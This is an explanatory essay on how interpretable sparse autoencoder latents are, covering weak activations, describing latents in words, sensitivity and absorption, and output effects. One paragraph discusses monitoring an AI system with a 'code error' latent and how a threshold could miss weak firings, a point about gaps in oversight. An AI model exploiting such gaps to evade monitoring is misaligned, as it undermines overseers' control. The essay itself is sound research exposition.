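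Weak activations are not always such a problem. When every activation counts equally, 81% of the Arabic latent's activations fit its label. But for a latent like the Golden Gate Bridge one, the sampling method can completely change the result. Suppose the activation range is divided into 11 equal intervals, and a latent always fits its label in the top six and never below them. Suppose also that one activation in ten falls in those six, and that these activations average 0.7 of the maximum while the rest average 0.1.

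| How the examples count | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|
| Equally from each of the 11 intervals | 55% |
| In proportion to the strength of the activation | 44% |
| Equally from each decile | 10% |

Every row describes the same latent, but equal intervals make it look fairly consistent because they greatly overrepresent strong activations. The blog post objects to this in Anthropic's latent pages and suggests that the pages also show what share of all activations each interval contains. Readers could then work out the other figures themselves.

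The best way to count depends on what the latent is used for. To explain the model's output, it makes sense to give more weight to strong activations, and a comment below the post proposes the measure in the second row. In monitoring, any activation can set off an alarm. The post gives the example of shutting an AI system down if a "code error" latent fires too often. If that latent were like the one in the table, nine out of ten activations would have nothing to do with errors in code. Raising the threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but the monitor would miss any errors on which the latent fires only weakly.

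Weak activations may also matter more to the model than their size suggests. Many latents are active at each token, and later parts of the model can combine them. The same comment describes a hypothetical latent that adds the Golden Gate Bridge latent to one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only strong activations could explain the combined latent when the bridge latent is very active, but not when both are weak. According to the comment, removing weak activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does.

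This makes Templeton and colleagues' observation about rounding less reassuring than it seems. Reconstruction error is squared, so rounding an activation of 1 to zero adds roughly 1 to the error, while rounding an activation of 10 to zero adds roughly 100. If an activation's effect on the model is proportional to its size, a hundred weak activations could together have ten times the effect of one strong activation but add no more error. A better test would be to round the weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

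The intruder results are some evidence that weak activations are not pure noise, because accuracy in the weakest decile would otherwise be 20%. But Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders keep only the 32 most active latents at each token and set the rest to zero, which may already remove the kind of activation that Templeton and colleagues want to round off. In Claude 3 Sonnet, where an average of up to 300 latents are active at a token, the weakest activations could be much noisier.

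A more drastic solution is to remove differences in strength. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained autoencoders whose activations can only be 0 or 1. The latents became significantly more interpretable, but reconstruction got worse, and the autoencoders produced more latents that fire extremely often and make no sense. When Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often latents fire, ordinary autoencoders did slightly better than binary ones. They suggest that it may be impossible to eliminate polysemanticity from neural activity. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weak activations, since it also removes the differences among strong ones.

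Replacing sparse autoencoders with transcoders has been more successful. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activity. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that labels for transcoder latents hold over a larger part of the activation range than labels for sparse autoencoder latents. Changing the training task should not have helped if weak activations were bound to be meaningless, so at least some of the inconsistency in ordinary latents probably comes from how researchers extract them.

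## Whether a meaning must be expressible in words

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if people can recognize what it responds to, while Elhage and colleagues also expect people to be able to put it into words. The two definitions pick out different latents only if people can recognize what some latents respond to but struggle to describe it. Much of the dispute is therefore factual, and researchers can test it by measuring both abilities.

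### Learning a concept without its name

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a concept without a name for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters through examples. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the 6-point gain was one more correct answer. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24.

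The study had no comparison group, and the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters also explained a good deal in words. One said that a bishop move was clever because it provoked a pawn move that White could exploit later. The study therefore suggests that people can learn a concept without being given its name, but not that they would be unable to describe it. Schut and colleagues also saw the reverse problem in the final set, where grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one.

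Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that many latents in image models are "non-verbal". They criticize methods that illustrate a latent by searching for a text prompt and generating images from it, because these methods can only produce images that some prompt leads to. They prove that this restriction can't improve the result and usually makes it worse. But the same is true of any restriction, so the proof doesn't show that the result is much worse for typical latents.

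By contrast, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes in words what activates neurons in V1 and V4, two visual areas of the monkey brain. It concludes that a description of visual features can express what most of these neurons respond to. If that were also true of latents, requiring a description would exclude few of them. But the descriptions revealed no fundamentally new properties of these well-studied areas, so researchers probably already had words for what the neurons respond to.

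*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) takes a position in between, proposing that people and machines need new words for concepts they don't share. A latent that nobody can name today could then get a name. People would still have to learn what the new word means, and if no existing words come close, they would have to do so mostly from examples, recognizing the theme before they could name it.

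### One group clicks and another writes

Colin and colleagues measured both abilities on latents from six image models. Two are supervised models, trained to classify labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). After excluding latents that fire on most images, the researchers had about 500 to 1,300 latents per model. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

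All participants first studied a latent's nine example images and their heat maps. In the first task, they then clicked where they expected the latent to fire in a new image. They saw only one new image, so they couldn't answer by rejecting the other one, the shortcut that Colin and colleagues had found in the two-image task.

The score compares the clicked point with the rest of the new image's heat map. Let p be the share of the image that is cooler than the clicked point, and m the share that is cooler than the map's average heat. Then:

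score = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose that 70% of an image is cooler than average and a participant clicks on a point hotter than 90% of the image. The click scores 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.2 / 0.3), or about 0.83. A click on the hottest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

That is only approximately right. Someone who clicks at random scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average. This equals 0.5 only if exactly half the image is cooler than average, and in the example it is 0.40. When a latent fires in one small area, most of the image is usually cooler than average, so random clicking scores lower than it does for a latent whose firing is more spread out.

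In the second task, participants wrote a one-sentence description and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. This task covered about 300 latents per model, sampled evenly across the range of clicking scores. The descriptions received two scores:

- *Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the images. CLIP, which can compare text with pictures, rates its similarity to a crop from each of the nine activating images, taken around the point where the latent fires most strongly. Descriptions paired with images from a different latent average 0.19, and actual scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35.
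- *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are.

The crops are meant to reward people for describing the latent and not just the main object. For one latent, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on whole images. On crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.261.

The tasks differ in which images they use as well as in whether they require words. Clicking tests people on a new image, while plausibility compares a description with images its writer has already seen. A participant who misunderstands a latent could still describe those nine images well. Agreement between participants doesn't rule this out, because they might all write "dog" for a latent that fires on collars. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model can't establish whether a description captures the latent. They use an outside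 model because the image models they tested offer no reliable way to check a description directly.

### The ranking of the six models

The clicking and plausibility columns below give each model's median, and the confidence column gives its average.

| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.860 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 0.803 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
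| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84. Colin and colleagues think the results of such different tasks are unlikely to match by coincidence, and suggest that either task "may suffice on its own" in future work.

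This conclusion rests on only six models, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.98. The order of the models also depends on the method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different type of heat map, ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, though ViT-B still came first. With each of the seven image-and-text models they tried as scorers, ViT-B also had the highest plausibility of the five models of its size, and SigLIP had the lowest. The difference between ViT-B and SigLIP is therefore more certain than the order of the models between them.

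The clicking and writing tasks may give similar results because both are easier when a latent fires in a small, well-defined area. Across the six models, heat map concentration correlated with clicking at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. A concentrated heat map shows one participant where to click and another what to write about. A model with many such latents would get high averages on both tasks, even if other factors made some latents easy to locate but hard to name.

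### Why averages don't identify the latents

Agreement between model averages doesn't show that the two tasks pick out the same latents. Suppose that people can locate 80% of the latents in one model, 60% in a second and 40% in a third, and can name the same percentage in each. The correlation between the models' percentages is then 1, but in the third model, anywhere from none to all of the latents people can locate could be ones they can also name.

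| People can locate | People can name | Smallest possible overlap | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The third model might have no latent that people can both locate and name. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring a relationship between individuals from a relationship between group averages.

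Colin and colleagues don't report a latent-by-latent correlation between the tasks. Their appendix shows examples of latents that people could both locate and name, only locate, only name, or neither locate nor name. A hypothetical latent for underwater scenes would be easy to name, but a participant could only guess which patch of water activates it most. A latent for a certain kind of curved edge might be easy to point to but hard to describe.

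The examples don't show how common each kind is, and some may be there by chance. There were about 8,900 clicks for 5,900 latents, or 1.5 per latent, and about 2.5 descriptions per latent in the second task, so a latent can look impossible to name because one or two people described it badly. Different people also did the two tasks, so even a clear example doesn't show that anyone recognized a theme they couldn't put into words.

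The researchers chose this design because they found, in a pilot on 80 neurons from DINOv2, that testing more neurons made the model's average more stable than repeating trials on fewer neurons did. Spreading the trials thinly makes sense for ranking models, but it leaves very little information about any one latent.

A latent-by-latent correlation would be easy to calculate from the data, since the latents in the describing task also have clicking scores. But random error would make it look too low:

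observed correlation ≈ true correlation · √(R₁ · R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between latents. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities were 0.3 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be only about 0.31. Someone seeing that figure might wrongly conclude that the tasks select mostly different latents.

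For text, the closest evidence comes from Paulo and Belrose, who compared human intruder scores with label-based scores. The intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a latent in the top half on the intruder task has about a 74% chance of being in the top half on fuzzing and a 67% chance on detection. Different tests would therefore select noticeably different sets of latents.

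Much of the disagreement between the tasks probably comes from differences other than the need for words, such as whether the rater sees highlighted tokens, and from the small number of human trials per latent. Fuzzing and detection both rely on labels, yet their scores correlated at only 0.71, and fuzzing agreed almost as well with the intruder task as with detection.

### Feeling sure and being right

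Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, although DINOv2 came last in clicking and second to last in plausibility. Its lead in confidence over ViT-B is only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, which is too small to suggest that its latents feel clearer. But participants were no less confident about DINOv2's latents than about ViT-B's, even though DINOv2's clicking score was 0.15 lower. Across the six models, the figures in the first table give a correlation of 0.04 between confidence and clicking, and 0.22 between confidence and plausibility.

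Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. Their appendix gives examples of individual latents that people named confidently but inaccurately, and others that they named well but with little confidence.

This is a problem for studies that ask only how interpretable a latent seems. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualizations of latents and neurons from image models and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. The study sensibly recruited people with no background in this kind of research to reduce the influence of the researchers' own expectations, but outsiders can also be wrong about whether they have understood something. A "Yes" doesn't show whether the student could have located the latent in a new image or described it correctly.

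How interpretable a latent seems also depends on how researchers present it. Zhou and colleagues generated images for 100 latents in three ways. Four people and two AI models described what each set of images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers measured how much the descriptions differed, giving more weight to descriptions with higher ratings.

| Method of generating images | Average human rating | Spread of descriptions |
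|---|---|---|
| MACO (adjusts an image to maximize activation) | 1.92 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer (works through text prompts) | 1.95 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS (their own method, without prompts) | 2.92 | 0.251 |

The latents were the same in every row, so the increase of almost a point came entirely from the pictures. The rating scale partly encourages this, because images also score higher for being visually informative. The ratings were a poor guide to whether people saw the same theme. Between the first two methods, the rating hardly changed but the spread fell by 9%. Between the second and third, the rating rose by almost a point but the spread fell by only 5%. With just three methods, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the DINOv2 result.

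Raters also differ from one another. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found synthetic images showing what activates a unit. The answers varied greatly, and taking part in the main experiment raised the ratings slightly for only one of the three units tested. The average rating from a small group may therefore depend heavily on who is in it.

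Psychologists have found a similar gap between felt and actual understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of them work, people gave themselves lower ratings. This suggests asking raters to write a description of a latent before they judge it.

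Writing a description probably won't be enough, though. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study rated descriptions they had written themselves, and their confidence was still a poor guide. A rater who writes "dog" for a latent that fires on collars has a complete description and no reason to doubt it, unlike someone who tries to explain a zipper and notices when they get stuck. Raters need to test their idea on new images and find out whether they were right. Colin, Oliver and Serre argue in a later position paper, *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (2026), that whether people can understand a model "can only be measured, not inferred".

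### When a name is necessary

The suggestion that either task may be enough to rank image models is reasonable, though it needs confirmation on more than six models. Clicking has the advantage that it doesn't require an outside model to judge people's sentences.

Someone who needs particular latents can't rely on that result. Marks and colleagues could not have used a high average for the whole model to decide which latents to switch off in their profession classifier. A person working alone might make such decisions by recognizing each latent's theme, but would need a description to explain the decisions to a colleague.

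It is also uncertain how far the image results apply to language models. Zhou and colleagues point out that text consists of discrete tokens, while images are continuous and have no comparable units to attach a meaning to. Naming should therefore be easier for text, since a rater can often take the label from the text itself, for instance when a latent fires only on the word "stop". Grammar may be an exception, since Marks and colleagues' raters often overlooked it in their descriptions. A rater who overlooks grammar might mark the right words in a new sentence and still write the wrong label.

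Locating a latent is also different in text. Colin and colleagues smoothed their heat maps, so a click near the right spot still scores well, but in text the token next to an activating one may not activate the latent at all. A small activating area also may not make a text latent easier to understand. Kissane and colleagues' "board" latent can fire on the single token "black" because of earlier text, so a rater who looked only at that token could not describe the latent correctly.

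A direct test for language models would have one group mark the tokens where they expect a latent to fire, without seeing a label, and another group describe the same latent. A third group could then mark the same texts using those descriptions. Comparing the first and third groups' marks with the latent's real activations would measure how well people recognize the latent's pattern and how well they describe it. The test would need far more than one or two responses per task for each latent.

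## Whether a latent must fire on everything its label covers

People can recognize a latent's theme and describe it well without knowing how much of the theme it covers, because activating examples don't show what the latent misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to respond to harmful requests. If it fires on all of them, studying it can show how the model handles harmful requests in general, but if it doesn't fire on many of them, researchers learn only about the ones that activate it.

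It isn't obvious whether the second latent is interpretable. Its examples could share a clear theme at every activation strength, and a rater could easily put that theme into words. Some researchers would still call the latent defective. Others would say that it responds to something narrower than harmful requests, so the label is wrong.

The dispute is about sensitivity, which is how often a latent fires on inputs that fit its theme. Specificity is how often the theme is present when the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues measured both for a few latents but put more effort into specificity, which they thought mattered more for ruling out polysemanticity. Nobody argues that sensitivity is enough by itself, since a latent that fired on every token would be perfectly sensitive to every theme.

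### The base64 latent

Bricken and colleagues' latent for base64 (binary data written as text), A/1/2357, has examples that are clearly base64, but its activations have a correlation of only 0.38 with the output of their program that tests for base64 strings. If the latent and the program each had only two outputs, yes or no, and the latent never fired outside base64, this correlation would mean that the latent fired on only about 14% of the tokens that the program counts as base64.

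Bricken and colleagues mostly blame the program, which also accepts hexadecimal, a notation that uses only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A separate latent fires on hexadecimal. But A/1/2357 also misses some genuine base64. In one string it does not fire on the single digits 2, 4, 7 and 9, and a second latent, A/1/2364, fires on such digits instead.

This division makes sense because of how the model's tokenizer splits text. Two digits in a row would form one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The two latents promote mostly the same tokens, but the digit latent promotes digits much less.

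A third latent, A/1/1544, also fires on base64, but its pattern wasn't obvious at first. Bricken and colleagues found a clue in the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The latent fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Its top examples contain stretches that decode to readable characters, while those of the other two latents don't.

In Bricken and colleagues' smaller autoencoder, which had 512 latents, a single latent seemed to cover all base64. The label "base64" fits that latent well but is too broad for any of the three base64 latents in the larger autoencoder. If A/1/2357 were labeled "letters in base64" instead, not firing on digits would no longer count as an error.

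### Concepts spread over many latents

Other concepts are divided in a similar way. The latent for Arabic script did not fire on five random examples of "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another latent for Arabic fired in exactly those places.

In July 2024, Anthropic tested whether this also happens with broader concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short texts and rated each from 0 to 10 for its relevance to a concept, such as brain science, transit infrastructure or tourist attractions. The researchers then checked whether the latents they had named after these concepts fired on the texts rated 9 or 10.

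Most of the latents did not fire on everything their labels covered. The brain science latent did not fire on a passage about why nerve fibers fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist attraction latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat. For each concept, other latents fired on more of the relevant texts, but they were sometimes less specific. The latent that fired most often on brain science texts seems to fire on descriptions of experiments with human subjects, whether or not these involve the brain.

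When Anthropic inspected the missed tokens, it often found other latents related to the concept, including one that fires very close to the word "brain". It concluded that several latents may together represent a broad topic, although this could not explain all the gaps. It also advised describing latents more cautiously, since a latent may be only subtly related to the concept it is named after.

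Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a real case like the "harmful requests" example. No single latent detected harmful intent well, though about 20 together could fit the training examples. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

Anthropic's test is similarly ambiguous. The researchers chose the concepts themselves, so a latent could fail because it is unreliable or because the concept was broader than what the latent responds to.

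### Absorption

Each base64 latent covers a part of the theme that a label can describe. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a messier division in an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to the word "short" in its various forms, fires there instead.

The model still identifies S as the first letter of "short". To locate this information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activity. The pattern of latent 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" pattern as the pattern of 6510 does, but 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off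 any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from 1085's pattern, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Autoencoder training encourages absorption because "short" always comes with "starts with S". Suppose each has its own pattern of length 1, the two patterns are at right angles, and both are present at a strength of 1. Two separate latents would then have a total activation of 2. A single latent whose pattern combines them can reconstruct the same activity equally well with an activation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty on total activation. Jin and colleagues prove that both this kind of penalty and a fixed limit on the number of active latents favor absorption.

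Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four known features. One was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have fired on.

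They contrast absorption with a harmless kind of splitting, in which one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". The rule separating those two latents is easy to see, while absorption leaves exceptions that are hard to predict from the examples. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that might fire on 95% of the tokens it should and miss an arbitrary 5%.

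Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more often in those with more latents or fewer active at a time. They think their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

### Testing sensitivity without a label

First letters are convenient to study because anyone can check them. Most latents have no comparable set of right answers, so researchers who use a label to find test texts can't tell whether a failure comes from the label or the latent. Tian and colleagues designed their test to avoid labels.

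They collect 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample weighted toward stronger activations. Each example consists of the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini reads the examples, with the activating tokens marked, and writes ten new texts that preserve what the examples have in common and vary as the examples do. The researchers run these texts through the model, and the latent's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

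In early trials, the writer also received a machine-written label. Fewer of the new texts then activated the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. The labels therefore probably cause at least some of the failures in label-based tests.

The main analysis used a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with about a million latents. Of the 2,061 latents tested, 1,347 had a label-prediction score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores across all tested latents was 0.24.

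Chance could explain some of the 82, since each latent was tested on only ten texts. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less. But even one score of 0.2 or less would be very unlikely, so most of the 23 must have scored low for some other reason. Eight latents in the sample had a high label-prediction score but a sensitivity of zero. For three of these, Tian and colleagues suspect that the new texts began too abruptly with the words meant to activate the latent.

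About 6% of the latents with high label-prediction scores scored poorly on sensitivity. Label-prediction tests can easily miss these latents, because most of the test passages where a latent doesn't fire are random text that doesn't fit its label.

### Were the new texts good enough?

A latent could also score badly because GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood its theme. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They looked only at latents with label-prediction scores of at least 0.9.

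| Source of the text | Number | Annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the latent, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable", one text "unrelated" |
| Real activating examples | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The failed texts did almost as well as the real ones, with a gap of four percentage points. With so few texts, the true gap could be around 20 points, but even then obviously bad writing would not explain most of the failures. At least one author was also an annotator, though the blinding should have limited any bias.

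Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. A smaller comparison showed the same trend in all seven types of autoencoder tested. Both divided concepts and absorption would produce this result, because a larger dictionary has room for more narrow latents, which can fire in place of a broad one on some inputs.

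These averages leave out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any with fewer than 15 activating examples, and any that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its examples once these were shortened. This removed 51% of the latents at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. The trend held when they changed the second cutoff, but the results still provide little evidence about rare latents or those that depend on distant context. Kissane and colleagues' "board" latent, for instance, depends on an earlier word that could be much more than ten tokens back.

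### Unreliable latent or over-broad label

A text written from the label "harmful requests" may fail to activate a latent simply because the label is too broad. Leaving out the label removes that explanation. If people can't distinguish the failed text from examples that do activate the latent, reading those examples more carefully probably wouldn't have produced a better label.

But the latent may follow a narrower rule that people don't notice. Suppose someone ran this test on A/1/1544, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote strings that look like base64 but decode to gibberish. The latent would not fire. Annotators can't decode base64 in their heads, so they would call the strings indistinguishable from the examples, and the latent would get a very low score even though it followed its rule correctly.

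In other cases there may be no rule to find. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied autoencoders that, like Paulo and Belrose's, keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents. They checked whether a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. One latent ranked last of the 128 allowed for the original sentence but 155th for a paraphrase, so it stopped firing. Latents closest to the cutoff stopped firing 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports something similar in other models, where many latents that stopped firing while the meaning stayed the same had scores close to zero rather than clearly negative.

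The hidden-rule problem also arises with paraphrasing. A latent for the word "stop" should not fire when a paraphrase uses "halt" instead. Huang and colleagues warn that their measure is "not a semantic oracle".

Huang and colleagues also disagree with Tian and colleagues about what lowers sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered, but that raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 reduced the average sensitivity of rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity with more active latents. The type of autoencoder can't fully explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues' smaller comparison included the type Huang and colleagues used, and larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity there too. Some of the disagreement may come from the different ways the two studies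 tested sensitivity.

The known examples support different conclusions:

| Latent | What it misses | A label that fits better |
|---|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | Single digits in base64 | "Letters in base64" |
| A/1/1544 | Base64 that doesn't encode text | "Base64 that encodes text" |
| 6510 | "Short" and some other S-words | "Starts with S", plus a list of exceptions |
| Latents near the cutoff | Some paraphrases | Possibly none |

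The first two latents are precise, and "base64" is too broad a label for them. The third, latent 6510, is harder to defend, because its exceptions reflect what lowered the autoencoder's training loss, while the model itself treats "short" as a word that starts with S. If a label could list every exception, 6510 would count as precise too, but so would any latent, however erratic. Blaming a broad label is therefore convincing only if someone can state the narrower rule briefly and use it to predict where the latent fires.

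Researchers could test this by extending Tian and colleagues' method. One rater would compare a latent's activating examples with the new texts that failed to activate it, and propose a rule that separates them. A second rater would use that rule to predict the latent's response to further texts. Accurate predictions would show that the original label was too broad. Repeated failures would suggest that the latent is unreliable, though raters could still miss a rule as obscure as the one for A/1/1544. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty only with artificial data, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), because they know which features are present and can count a latent's misses directly.

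If the "harmful requests" latent fired only on requests about weapons, "requests about weapons" would be an accurate label, and the latent would be interpretable with that label. Anyone monitoring a model for harmful requests would still need other latents, or a different method, to detect the others.

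## Whether the latent's effect on the output must fit its meaning

Monitoring a model for harmful requests only requires latents that activate on those requests, but explaining why the model refuses them also requires knowing how the latents affect its output. In most rating studies, raters judge only what activates a latent, and it counts as interpretable if they understand when it activates, regardless of its effect on the model's predictions.

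Bricken and colleagues set a stricter standard. They want people to be able to interpret both when a latent is active and how it affects later layers, with the two interpretations consistent. Their rubric for human ratings therefore also gives points for the output tokens.

### Why effects are independent evidence

An autoencoder learns from a model's internal activity, which depends on the text as well as on the model. A latent that fires on Arabic might only show that Arabic text consists of unusual tokens, since these would produce unusual activity even in an untrained network. But the autoencoder is trained without any information about what later layers do with its latents, so if the Arabic latent also makes Arabic tokens more likely to come next, that must be because of how the model works.

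In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. They then had a language model label the latents and take the fuzzing test. The scores were often similar to those for trained models, especially with the largest model. They fell to about chance only when the researchers fed in fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word produced a different input each time. The latents from random networks mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens, and the fuzzing scores did not reveal this difference from trained networks.

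Bricken and colleagues had seen a clearer difference between trained and randomized weights in their one-layer model. After they shuffled the weights, the latents responded to single tokens or to seemingly arbitrary parts of code and other text. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap for small models, so the two results are compatible. An output test should reject many of the random-network latents that pass fuzzing, because a random network hasn't learned to use them.

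For the Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues first estimated which tokens it promotes, and found mostly tokens that make up Arabic characters. Such an estimate can exaggerate a latent's importance, for example when the effect is too small to matter. They therefore switched the latent off on real text, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum while the model continued the text. The continuation fitted the latent's theme.

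To test many more latents, they gave Claude a label it had written from activating examples and asked whether the latent would promote particular output tokens. Half of the tokens were among those the latent promotes most, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Corrected for lucky guesses, these scores are about 48% and 16%.

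A reader can learn something about a latent's effect on the output from a label based on its inputs, but the label leaves out a lot. The label should match the effect most closely in a one-layer model, where the latent affects the predictions almost directly. In a larger model, many later layers can change the effect.

### Latents that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The latent fires where such a word is likely to come next. These inputs have no simple description, because a label writer would have to work out how the model predicts those words, and the input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection. The words the latent promotes are easier to label because they form an obvious group.

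They designed intervention scoring for latents like this. They cut off a text at the first token on which the latent fires, amplify the latent, and record which next tokens become more likely. A language model reads ten such cases and writes a label for the effect. The researchers then have Gemma continue 30 other texts, with and without the amplification, and a language model estimates how probable the label is as a description of each continuation:

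score = average of [ln P(label, given the amplified text) − ln P(label, given the normal text)]

If a label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 50 after the amplified text, its log probability rises by ln 20, or about 3.0. Amplifying any latent enough would make the model repeat a few tokens, which are easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare latents only at settings that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

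In layer 32, labels for real latents scored clearly higher than labels for random latents or labels from other latents. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents with poorly described inputs tended to have slightly clearer effects. There was little correlation in the early layers, where hardly any effects were easy to describe.

These results don't show whether a latent's effect on the output fits its inputs, because each latent had one label for its inputs and another for its effect. A latent could score well on both tests even if it fired on recipes and promoted legal terms.

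Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested each label against both the inputs that activate the latent and the latent's effect on the output. For the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should activate the latent and others that should not, and they compared the latent's average activation on the two groups. For the output test, they generated one set of texts with the latent amplified and two more with other latents amplified. A model rater then chose which of the three sets best matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

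Labels written from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels written from promoted tokens did better on the output test. For one group of latents in Gemma 2 2B, the input-based labels passed the output test 49% of the time, and the output-based labels passed it 55% to 56% of the time. Correcting for guessing lowers those figures to about 24% and 33%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, so it may have failed some accurate labels. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did better on both tests.

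Output-based labels are also available for latents with no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma latents that Neuronpedia lists as never firing, and used the tokens each one promotes and suppresses to construct up to 1,600 prompts for it. In the residual stream (the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to), 62% of the latents fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9% in another part of the network. Some may have fired by luck, given so many attempts, but a rater with only Neuronpedia's examples would have had no basis for interpreting any of the 1,850.

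### How often the two sides match

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Neither description is enough alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". It isn't obvious whether this latent's effect fits its meaning.

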